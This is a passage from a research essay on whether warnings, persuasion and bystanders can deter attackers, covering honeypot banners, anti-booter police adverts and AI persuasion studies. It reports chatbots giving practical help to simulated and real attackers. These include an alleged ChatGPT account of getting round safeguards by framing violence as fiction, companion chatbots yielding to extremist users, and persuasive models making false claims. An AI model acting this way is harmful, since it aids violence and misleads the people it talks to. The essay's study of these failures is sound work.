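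Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, points out that intruders with administrator access made up about three-quarters of the sample. They were more likely to change file permissions when they saw the warning banner, perhaps to keep control of the machine. The warning worked better on the other quarter, who could do less harm. They typed less but didn't stop.

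Sobesto counted the attacks that intruders launched from the decoys against other people's computers, which is the closest any of these studies came to measuring harm. In one experiment with 939 decoys, intruders launched 121 attacks from decoys with a legal warning and 124 from decoys without one. Three decoys accounted for 152 of the 245 attacks, so the totals mostly reflect a few very active intruders. A second experiment ran for 19 months with 2,914 decoys, some of which showed the surveillance banner, ran visible monitoring software, or both. Intruders launched attacks from only 86 of the decoys, and neither the banner nor the software had a significant effect on the total number of attacks.

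### Were the intruders people?

All of this assumes that somebody read the banner. Maimon told Roberts that the intruders were "people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer". Vetterl doubted this because each decoy rejected 150 to 200 passwords before it let anyone in. Few people would type that many guesses by hand, but a script could do it easily.

He repeated the experiment on the same university's network for a year, from June 2018. This time, some decoys showed the legal warning, some showed no message, and some showed *Lorem ipsum*, meaningless Latin filler text, cut to the same length as the warning. If the warning works because of what it means, it should do better than the nonsense.

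Across 410 computers and 3,795 intrusions, neither text had a significant effect on how long intruders stayed. Vetterl also found that nobody typed at a keyboard in 3,619 of the intrusions, and some of those connections would never have displayed a banner. The remaining 176 intrusions came from 25 internet addresses.

In a second experiment, anyone who guessed a password on one of 50 decoys in Cambridge had to copy a digit before going further. The decoys received 23.3 million connections in a year. Visitors found a working password 78,493 times and copied the digit 99 times. Vetterl then invited those 99 to fill in a survey about why they did it, but only four opened it and none finished.

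A banner can still affect a script, which may explain the earlier results. After breaking in, a typical script looks for the symbol that shows a computer is ready for commands. It may read only the first few hundred characters, so a long notice can push the symbol past that point. The script then stops, and the log shows a short visit with no commands, just as it would if the warning had deterred a person.

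Vetterl concludes that banners have no deterrent effect, but his data can't support that conclusion for people, because he had too few human intruders to analyse separately. The earlier intruders may have included more people. Sobesto measured the gaps between keystrokes on the Maryland decoys and found that some were regular, like a program's, and others irregular, like a person's, but he couldn't say how many intruders of each kind there were. The human intruders may not have understood the banner, which was in English.

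The banner trials therefore provide little evidence about human attackers either way. A better one would have to recruit people, and Vetterl suggests leaking the decoys' passwords on criminal forums, where a person is more likely to pick them up. It would also need the nonsense text. (An AI agent can read a banner, unlike the scripts in these trials, so notices addressed to agents need tests of their own.)

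### Adverts about cheap attacks

The British police had more success with people who had not yet attacked anyone. Websites called booters charge $10 to $20 a month to carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock a rival out of a match. Using a booter is illegal in most countries, but users commonly tell each other that it is harmless and more or less allowed.

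From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts told them that such attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, assuming that booter customers mostly attack people in their own country.

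Attacks had been growing in both countries during 2017. While the adverts ran, attacks kept growing in the United States but levelled off in Britain. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks in Britain stayed flat until August, then began to rise again.

The same study measured what arrests, sentences and closures did to attacks worldwide.

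| Action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing of a British teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, October 2018, alongside other disruptions | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
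| Closure of the booter market on the site HackForums, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| NCA adverts | British growth stopped | 7 to 8 months |

The adverts' effect lasted longest, but they only stopped attacks from increasing, while the other actions temporarily reduced them. After Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge. The adverts, which used no force, were not followed by a similar rise.

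Collier and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the adverts stopped the growth in attacks, because the NCA showed them to a whole country and something else might have happened there at the same time. The vDOS sentence came just before the adverts began, and the police closed Webstresser while the adverts were running. But the sentence reduced British attacks for only three weeks, and the closure had no clear effect in Britain, so neither explains the seven months without growth.

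The researchers think the adverts mainly kept new customers away and may not have affected people who already used booters. That makes sense, because a beginner who believes booting is legal can learn something from the advert, and he gives up little by staying out if he only wanted to win a game. The campaign is probably the best evidence in this field that a true statement can prevent attacks, but the people it deterred were among the least determined attackers.

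The NCA ran a second campaign in 2020, which also covered searches for software that secretly takes over a computer (Krebs on Security, 2020). Since then, police in several countries have combined warnings with seizures. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes a 2025 study of two waves of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023. Visitors to a seized booter found a page that honestly explained the closure and the law, and the researchers logged more than 20 million visits to it. Police also used deception, setting up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning.

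After the first wave, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks. The second wave had almost no measurable effect. More than half of the booters from the first wave came back, typically within a day, though with far fewer visitors. The operators who rebuilt their sites had plainly understood the message. The study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the seizures.

The latest round is much larger. ThaiCERT's *Operation PowerOFF Identifies Over 75,000 DDoS Users, Shuts Down 53 Illegal Domains* (2026) reports that police from 21 countries sent emails and letters to more than 75,000 people who had used booters. They also arrested four people. The US Department of Justice announced that American agencies and the Dutch police have also begun their own search adverts. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* adds that police sent warnings through the blockchains that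 customers use to pay.

These announcements report how many warnings were sent, but not whether the warnings prevented any attacks. The letters were well suited to a randomised trial because they went to known customers, some of whom had presumably paid for attacks many times. If the police had delayed a randomly chosen half of the letters by three months, they could have compared the two groups and learned whether a warning stops people who have already paid for attacks from doing it again.

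### People who search for abuse material

Researchers have run randomised trials of warnings about sexual images of children. They can't ethically offer people such images, so Jeremy Prichard and colleagues at the University of Tasmania advertised a fake site that claimed to have "barely legal" pornography, meaning pornography of adults who look younger. Just over 400 men clicked on the advert. Some went straight to the site's entrance. The others first saw one of four warnings: that the material could harm viewers, that it could harm the people in it, that the police could trace visitors, or that it might be illegal.

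Fewer men tried to enter the site after a warning about the police or the law than after no warning. This trial recruited men through an advert, unlike the banner trials, so scripts are much less of a concern. But these men had clicked once, perhaps only out of curiosity, and the researchers couldn't see whether those who turned back went to another site.

The warning that comes closest to a conversation is reThink, a chatbot that two British charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, added to Pornhub's British site in 2022. When someone searched for a term associated with child abuse, the chatbot appeared, told them that child abuse material is illegal, and offered confidential help to stop. It followed a script, so it couldn't argue the way a language model could.

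Joel Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues evaluated the chatbot. In 82 per cent of the sessions that set off the warning, the user didn't search for such material again. Searches for it on the British site also fell over time. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, but only 1,656 people asked for more information about the helpline.

The 82 per cent is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group. Everyone who used a banned term got the warning and no search results. If, say, 75 per cent would have given up after seeing an empty page alone, the warning and the chatbot changed the behaviour of only 7 in 100. The Google trial mentioned earlier, which compared two versions of a notice, found a difference about half that size.

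In the other 18 per cent of sessions, people read the warning and searched again. They are the closest to determined offenders in these studies, and very little is known about them. Some may have mistyped or been testing the filter. Others may have moved to sites with no warnings, which the evaluation could not cover. A later trial could show people who search a second time either the same warning or a different one, such as an offer to chat with a counsellor, and compare how many in each group search a third time.

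### Gangs that gave back the key

Extortion gangs are much more like the opponent the hospital guard faces, and a few have given health services a decryption key for free. The Düsseldorf attackers did so straight after the police told them they had hit a hospital. It is less clear why the attackers did so in two other well-known cases.

In May 2021 the Conti gang locked the computers of Ireland's health service and demanded about $20 million. The government refused to pay. Six days after the attack, the gang handed over a working key for free, but said it would still sell or publish patients' data unless the health service paid.

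Sympathy alone doesn't explain this, since the gang kept threatening to expose the patients. Fear of the police fits the timing better. A week before the Irish attack, another gang had shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. The US government responded so forcefully that that gang announced it was closing. Conti may not have wanted to be next. It may also have decided that the Irish government, having publicly refused to pay, would never buy the key, but that it could still make money from the data.

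The key helped, though the health service still needed about four months to restore its systems. An independent review later found it unclear how much data the service could have recovered without the key. By handing it over, the gang gave up very little money and helped patients a great deal.

When LockBit gave the SickKids hospital in Toronto the key to unlock its files, it cited a rule that barred its partners from locking a hospital's files if that might kill someone, but let them steal its data. The gang took 13 days to hand over the key. By then, the attack had been in the news for more than a week and the hospital had restored many systems itself.

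Bad publicity about sick children at Christmas seems a more likely reason for the free key than the gang's rule, although the rule gave the gang a way to back down without seeming weak. If the rule had been the main cause, other hospitals should have received free keys too. But when the NCA and its partners took over LockBit's servers in 2024, they found that the gang's affiliates had attacked more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies in under two years.

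A newer case supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 a group calling itself Radiant stole the records of about 8,000 children from Kido, a chain of nurseries based in London. It published photographs and addresses of some of the children to make the company pay. The public was disgusted, and other criminals reportedly were too. Within about a week the group took the pictures down, apologised and said it had deleted everything.

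This happened without anyone having to threaten Radiant, but its members had good reason to fear the police, who arrested two 17-year-olds a few days later. The members also seem to have been beginners who hadn't foreseen how people would react. And the parents can't check a promise to delete stolen photographs, whereas a hospital can test a decryption key on a locked file.

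## How well does AI persuade, and has it been tried on would-be attackers?

Nobody argued with the people in the warning trials, whereas a language model can answer each objection as it comes. In experiments, it now changes more minds than highly skilled people do. But those experiments mostly involve paid volunteers with nothing to lose by changing their minds, so the results are a poor guide to how well it would persuade someone who is planning an attack.

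### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with a model or a person trying to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

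The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Randomly chosen online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours studying their old conversations and the replies the AI would have given. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

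The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, after about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more. This is less of a problem for the hospital's guard, which might only need to change the extortionist's mind for one night. It matters more with the young man who thinks a minority is taking over his town, because he could go back to watching propaganda the next day.

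### Facts, true and false

The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. Its average reply was 294 words and started almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People and models that made more claims changed more minds.

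Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A model told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Recasting the argument in moral terms was less effective than the simple instruction, and so was "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

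Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages. So a guard may lose little persuasive power if it refuses to exploit the extortionist's weaknesses, which would be manipulation on some accounts.

Persuasive models were often inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners rarely notice, since people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied.

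But false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the 2025 researchers told a model to make up information, it changed no more minds than when they told it to use facts. Perhaps a model that has to produce dozens of facts runs out of true ones and continues with false ones. The guard would run out sooner, since there may be only five or six facts about tonight's attack that should affect the extortionist's decision. If it sent him 37 claims, most would be padding and might just wear him down.

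Attackers can use persuasive AI too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. An honesty rule therefore limits a speaker more when the facts are against it. The guard can truthfully say that the attack is hurting patients, but it can't say that the police are close if they aren't.

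### Open and covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

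Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The secret persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, so its users may have heard far fewer arguments, and the difference doesn't prove that openness itself is more persuasive. Still, the results give little reason to think that an AI guard would persuade better if it were allowed to hide its purpose.

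The researchers conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the results of these studies haven't carried over to the real world at all. That may be reassuring about elections, but it also suggests that the guard will have trouble persuading the extortionist, who isn't paid to keep reading and can stop as soon as he gets bored.

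### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The young man's belief about a takeover of his town resembles a conspiracy theory, and some of the most surprising results in AI persuasion involve conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a theory they believed and discuss it with a model that argued against it. Participants' belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which is very large for a short conversation. Earlier corrections usually had modest effects, and often had none on committed believers.

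The same three researchers have since tried to find out which part of the conversation persuades people. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, whose confidence in their theory initially averaged about 81 out of 100.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
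| First | The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| First | The AI may not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
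| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment couldn't reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. Knowing the AI's purpose may matter, because *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning about persuasive AI made people harder to persuade. The extortionist wouldn't need the warning, because he already knows the purpose of a hospital's guard.

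The police negotiators' rule that rapport must come before influence may still hold for people in a crisis, although these results seem to contradict it. Someone discussing the moon landings on a laptop isn't in a crisis and can follow an argument from the start, but the porter who is deleting the rota in a rage may need someone to listen first.

In the versions that used evidence, even participants who said their theory was very important to their worldview lowered their confidence in it by an average of 8 points. The effect was smaller among people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak, and many committed extremists probably think the same.

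Most participants also still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false. Suppose the young man responds like the average participant, and the value he puts on a successful attack falls in proportion to his confidence in the takeover. His confidence would fall from about 80 to 66, which in the earlier model would cut that value, G, from 100 to 82. G would have to fall to 75 to stop even the less committed attacker. His confidence might fall much further than average, though, and if he were one of the 23 per cent he might lose his reason for attacking altogether.

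### AI replies to hateful posts

AI-written arguments have worked less well outside the laboratory. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment with 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X (formerly Twitter). Some got a reply that a language model had written for their post, others got a generic reply the researchers had prepared in advance, and a control group got no reply. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of online abuse.

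The generic warning reduced hate speech, but the AI's tailored replies didn't, and the researchers found signs that they could make things worse. One possible reason is that people are more likely to defend a post when a reply takes up its details, while a short generic notice gives them less to argue with.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the human counterspeech trials, in which empathy did best and warnings had no consistent effect. The wording may matter more than the type of message, or some of these small effects may be due to chance. Success with volunteers who agreed to a conversation doesn't show that an AI can calm down a stranger who is in the middle of insulting someone.

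### How volunteers differ from attackers

The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, and those in the 2026 contest with debaters earned about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations might respond differently. An attacker who meets the guard hasn't agreed to hear its arguments, and he may have come to the chat only to make a demand.

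Volunteers also give up very little by changing their minds. Almost half of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but nothing in their lives depended on their answers. The largest sacrifice in the experiments was giving away £1 that the participant had just received. If they changed their minds, the extortionist would have to write off weeks of work and perhaps explain himself to his partners, and the young man might lose friends who share his beliefs.

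Opinions about policy also differ from plans. The extortionist could fully agree about the harm to patients and still want the money. Conspiracy believers are more like the young man, because a false belief is part of his reason for attacking. But the researchers chose them for their beliefs, and most people who believe in a conspiracy never attack anyone.

None of these experiments recruited people planning violence or measured whether attacks were prevented. They show that AI can change what many willing listeners believe. That might help with someone who is wavering, such as the extortionist's junior partner, but for a determined attacker it only suggests that persuasion is worth trying.

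### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Some attackers talk to chatbots, though usually for help with their plans. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Over several months, a chatbot has many chances to argue against the plan, possibly more than anyone else in the attacker's life.

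The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 has caused more political trouble for an AI company than any other case. OpenAI revealed afterwards that it had banned the shooter from ChatGPT without telling the authorities, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, add that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police.

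What ChatGPT told the 18-year-old shooter is less certain. In September, Mark Follman alleged in a *Mother Jones* investigation that the chatbot had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. Follman was still waiting for answers from OpenAI when Vennavally-Rao interviewed him for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

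Later reports made further allegations. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version of the investigation in a Canadian magazine, quotes the chatbot as saying "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a claim that the chatbot also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

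If the allegations are true, ChatGPT helped with the preparations and made the violence more vivid. We can't tell from this case whether a good argument would have worked, because nothing in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT seriously tried one.

Canada's federal government threatened to intervene soon after the ban became public. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). The shooting also prompted new work on how chatbots should respond to people drifting towards violence.

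Cases like this are a biased sample, because they come to light through attacks, arrests and lawsuits. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, analyses twelve violent plots in which someone used a chatbot. If a chatbot talked someone out of a plan, that person probably never told anyone, so researchers wouldn't know to include the case.

### Tests with simulated users

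Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they send chatbots the kind of messages attackers might write. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots this way in late 2025, posing as users who were planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave practical help in about 75 per cent of their replies and discouraged violence in 12 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Anthropic's Claude discouraged it in 76 per cent. If each chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other nine discouraged it in about 5 per cent on average.

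Newer tests involve longer conversations and people who haven't yet made a plan. The most developed is probably Elevate, which the Christchurch Call Foundation built with Digital Public Square. The foundation grew out of an agreement that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice of the foundation explains how her team tested 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the simulated user looks for information about extremism, and the chatbot should recognise the risk and withhold some or all of its answer. In others the user talks about a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making him more extreme.

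The criteria came from workshops with governments, researchers, campaigners and technology companies, who agreed most in three areas. The most basic requirement is that a chatbot must not escalate the user's ideology by endorsing an extremist idea or bringing one up itself. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges think it failed. Rice says the team didn't require all the judges to agree because people reasonably disagree about when angry talk becomes dangerous.

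Majority voting is sensible, but it can hide important disagreements. If two of five judges think a reply to an angry teenager would push him towards violence, the chatbot still passes. Reporting how often the judges were split would be useful, particularly if the minority were the people who work with extremists.

Elevate tests whether a chatbot avoids doing harm, which is a lower standard than talking someone down. A chatbot could pass an information scenario by politely refusing to answer and leave the user as angry as before. The test also can't measure whether a real person would calm down, because the user is simulated. His reactions depend on how the designers imagined him, as the simulated gunman's do in police training.

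Another set of tests shows that the user can do the persuading. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined chatbots' replies at different stages of radicalisation. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes how Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually gave way to a user who blamed feminism for harming men. After ten exchanges, it said it would no longer defend feminism. Another chatbot, Arya, told a user who was afraid of migrants that they should buy guns and form a patrol of "trusted White men".

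Before a hospital lets an AI guard argue with anyone, testers should spend hours trying to persuade it to abandon its position. If it gives in within ten exchanges, it shouldn't be debating a professional extortionist.

### Refuse, argue, refer or report

A chatbot that suspects someone is planning violence can respond in several ways, and most of them can be combined.

| Response | What it might achieve | Main drawback |
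|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Denies him help with the attack | He can ask another chatbot or invent a pretext |
| Argue | Gives him a reason to stop | He may ignore it, or win the argument |
| Refer | Puts him in touch with someone who can stay in contact | He has to accept the offer |
| Report | Lets the police act even if he won't stop | Many of the people reported will be harmless |

Refusal is the only one of the four that works without anyone else's cooperation. The chatbot withholds help, which is blocking rather than persuasion. This stops a determined attacker only if he can't get the same help elsewhere, and it also turns away some harmless users, such as a novelist with a question about shotguns.

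When the chatbot refuses, it could make its best argument in a few sentences and offer to keep talking. In the conspiracy experiments, one tailored message was about 79 per cent as effective as a whole conversation, though Hackenburg and colleagues found a bigger advantage for conversation on political issues. A short argument would give the young man something to think about but little chance to pressure the chatbot into helping, although nobody knows whether it would work on him.

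An AI has more reason to argue at length when the person seems ambivalent. Ending the conversation with someone who says he wants to hurt people but is frightened of himself would waste a chance to dissuade him. But if he mainly wants to know where the school's exits are, each further exchange gives him another chance to get something useful.

An AI can refer a would-be attacker to a human helper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired the company ThroughLine to direct users to crisis support when they seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. In April 2026 ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism and discussing it with the Christchurch Call, Free Malaysia Today reports. A human helper could meet the young man, learn about his family and still be in touch with him a month later, which matters because the effects of a single conversation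 fade.

Blasiak (2026) notes in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that people who are becoming radicalised online rarely turn up in offline prevention programmes. A chatbot might reach them, but many will probably turn down its offer of help. Very few people who saw the reThink chatbot asked about its helpline, and people who think their planned violence is justified have even less reason to want help. An evaluation should therefore measure how many people speak to a helper and what they do in the following months, rather than how many see a phone number.

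Reporting doesn't depend on the user's consent, but attackers are so rare that even an accurate system could flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 200 of them plan a serious attack in a given year. A monitoring system catches 180 of them and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 2 in 100 reports would concern a real attacker. The police would get nearly 30 reports a day, and might soon stop taking them seriously.

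A company can reduce the number by having trained staff review each case and by reporting only people who name a target or describe concrete preparations. But a stricter rule will miss more attackers, including those who keep their plans vague or call them fiction. Banning an account without reporting it avoids false accusations, but it ends the company's contact with the user and leaves him free to go elsewhere.

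People who know that a chatbot may report them will tell it less. The company will miss some warnings of attacks, and an ambivalent teenager may lose the only listener he trusts. If the company didn't disclose the policy, more users would confess, but only because they believed their conversations were private. An honest chatbot has to say beforehand when it will involve the police. It should also apply the same rule to everyone, so that it can mention the rule during a conversation as a warning and not as a threat.

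## Can bystanders be persuaded to protect the target?

A defender can also turn to outsiders other than the police. If the extortionist ignores every argument, the guard can still talk to the technician, who wouldn't lose a ransom by listening. Bystanders are usually easier to persuade than attackers for that reason, but how much persuading them helps depends on what the defender asks them to do.

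Suppose the sacked porter, now locked out of the rota, comes to the hospital and starts shoving the manager who dismissed him. The extortionist is still looking for a password. The guard could ask four things of the people nearby.

| Request | Example | What has to go right | Main risk to the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in | A visitor gets between the porter and the manager | The porter calms down or someone holds him back | The porter hits him |
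| Raise the alarm | A friend who has read the porter's messages tells security | Security believes her and acts | She loses a friend, or turns out to be wrong about him |
| Get to safety | Staff leave the corridor | They leave in time | Usually small |
| Refuse help | The technician doesn't give the extortionist a password | He can't get one elsewhere | He threatens her next |

Stepping in is the only option that requires the bystander to face the attacker and change what he does. Refusing to help the attacker can work even if he is as determined as ever, because it lowers his chance of success.

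### Who steps in

John Darley and Bibb Latané found in experiments that a person is less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted the experiments. Supposedly, 38 people watched the murder for half an hour without helping, though later researchers have questioned that account. For decades, it was the standard story psychologists used to teach that bystanders tend to do nothing.

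The bystander effect makes each person in a crowd less likely to help, but a victim needs only one person to help. Suppose a person alone would help 70 per cent of the time, and each of 16 people in a crowd would help only 15 per cent of the time. If the 16 decided independently, at least one of them would help about 93 per cent of the time.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied street-camera footage of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. From 1,225 clips, they kept 219 that clearly showed a conflict between at least two people before any police arrived. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, with about 16 bystanders present on average. In 90.9 per cent of the clips, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim, and the average clip had nearly four such people. Help was more likely when more bystanders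 were present, and the rate didn't clearly differ between the three cities.

Earlier studies had found much less intervention. One based on official records found it in 10.8 per cent of assaults, and observers in bars saw someone try to calm things down in 26 to 40 per cent. Many interventions in a chaotic fight probably go unrecorded or unnoticed. Philpot and colleagues also used a broad definition that counted even an open-handed calming gesture. But their clips had no sound, so the count leaves out anyone who only shouted "calm down".

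The 90.9 per cent measures how often bystanders tried to intervene, not how often they succeeded. In *The Helpful Bystander*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) give their impression that persistent efforts usually calm a conflict, but this is much weaker evidence than a count. The study also excluded robberies, which attackers are more likely to have planned. It therefore shows that people will often try to stop a porter, but provides very little evidence about what happens when they face a determined attacker.

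Stepping in was fairly safe in the same kind of footage. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, followed the bystanders in 93 of the clips. Of the 337 people who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6 per cent) were attacked, mostly with a single hit or a few shoves, compared with one of the 602 uninvolved bystanders. The risk was higher in two other samples. In assaults reported to the Copenhagen police, just over one in ten peacemakers got hurt, and in a study of young people who intervened in sexual assaults, 17.8 per cent were hurt or threatened.

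Bystanders were more likely to intervene in more dangerous conflicts, according to an article by the same researchers for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. So a defender may not need to spend much effort persuading people to act. It may be more useful to tell them how to intervene safely.

### What training changes

Many American colleges train students to intervene when they see signs of a possible sexual assault. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) reviewed 27 studies of such training, 21 of them randomised trials. One to four months later, trained students reported intervening more often than untrained ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. The reviewers estimate this could mean about five more acts of intervention a month, though an act could be as simple as walking a drunk friend home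 from a party.

Six months or more after the training, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Only four studies measured it that late, so the effect could have disappeared or hardly shrunk. Trained students still said they intended to intervene more, so asking only about intentions would have made the effect seem longer-lasting than asking what students had done.

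Nearly all the results rely on students' own reports, and students who have just taken a course on intervening know which answers their teachers hope for. The people who designed a programme often evaluated it too.

The review found no effect on sexual assault, but the studies measured only whether trained students reported committing assaults themselves. They didn't measure whether the students had prevented assaults by other people, which is the purpose of bystander training. The training apparently doesn't stop would-be attackers who take it, but these studies don't show how many are stopped by friends who took it.

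### Classmates who report a plan

People who plan violence often tell someone. The US Secret Service studied 67 foiled plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Friends and classmates most often noticed a plotter talking about an attack, and their reports repeatedly led adults to the plan in time. This is among the best evidence in the field that bystanders can stop a prepared attacker without having to argue with him.

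But the study can't show how often a report prevents an attack, because it includes only plots that failed, and some of the 67 might have failed even without a report. An earlier study by the Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks that took place. In about four out of five, at least one other person, usually a peer, had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. So peers often know about a plan beforehand, whether or not it is carried out.

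A defender who wants classmates to speak up has to address their reasons for keeping quiet. A boy may think his friend is joking, or fear that the police will ruin the friend's life over a remark. A school can honestly tell him who will read his report and what they usually do first, but it can't promise that his friend won't get into trouble. If it makes that promise and breaks it once, the next boy will probably say nothing.

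### One yes is enough

Having more bystanders helps a victim in the street, but it also gives an extortionist more people to try for a password. Suppose he can try 20 members of staff, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, he has about a 64 per cent chance of getting a password from at least one of them. If the guard's warnings cut each person's chance of giving in to 1 per cent, the extortionist's chance falls to about 18 per cent.

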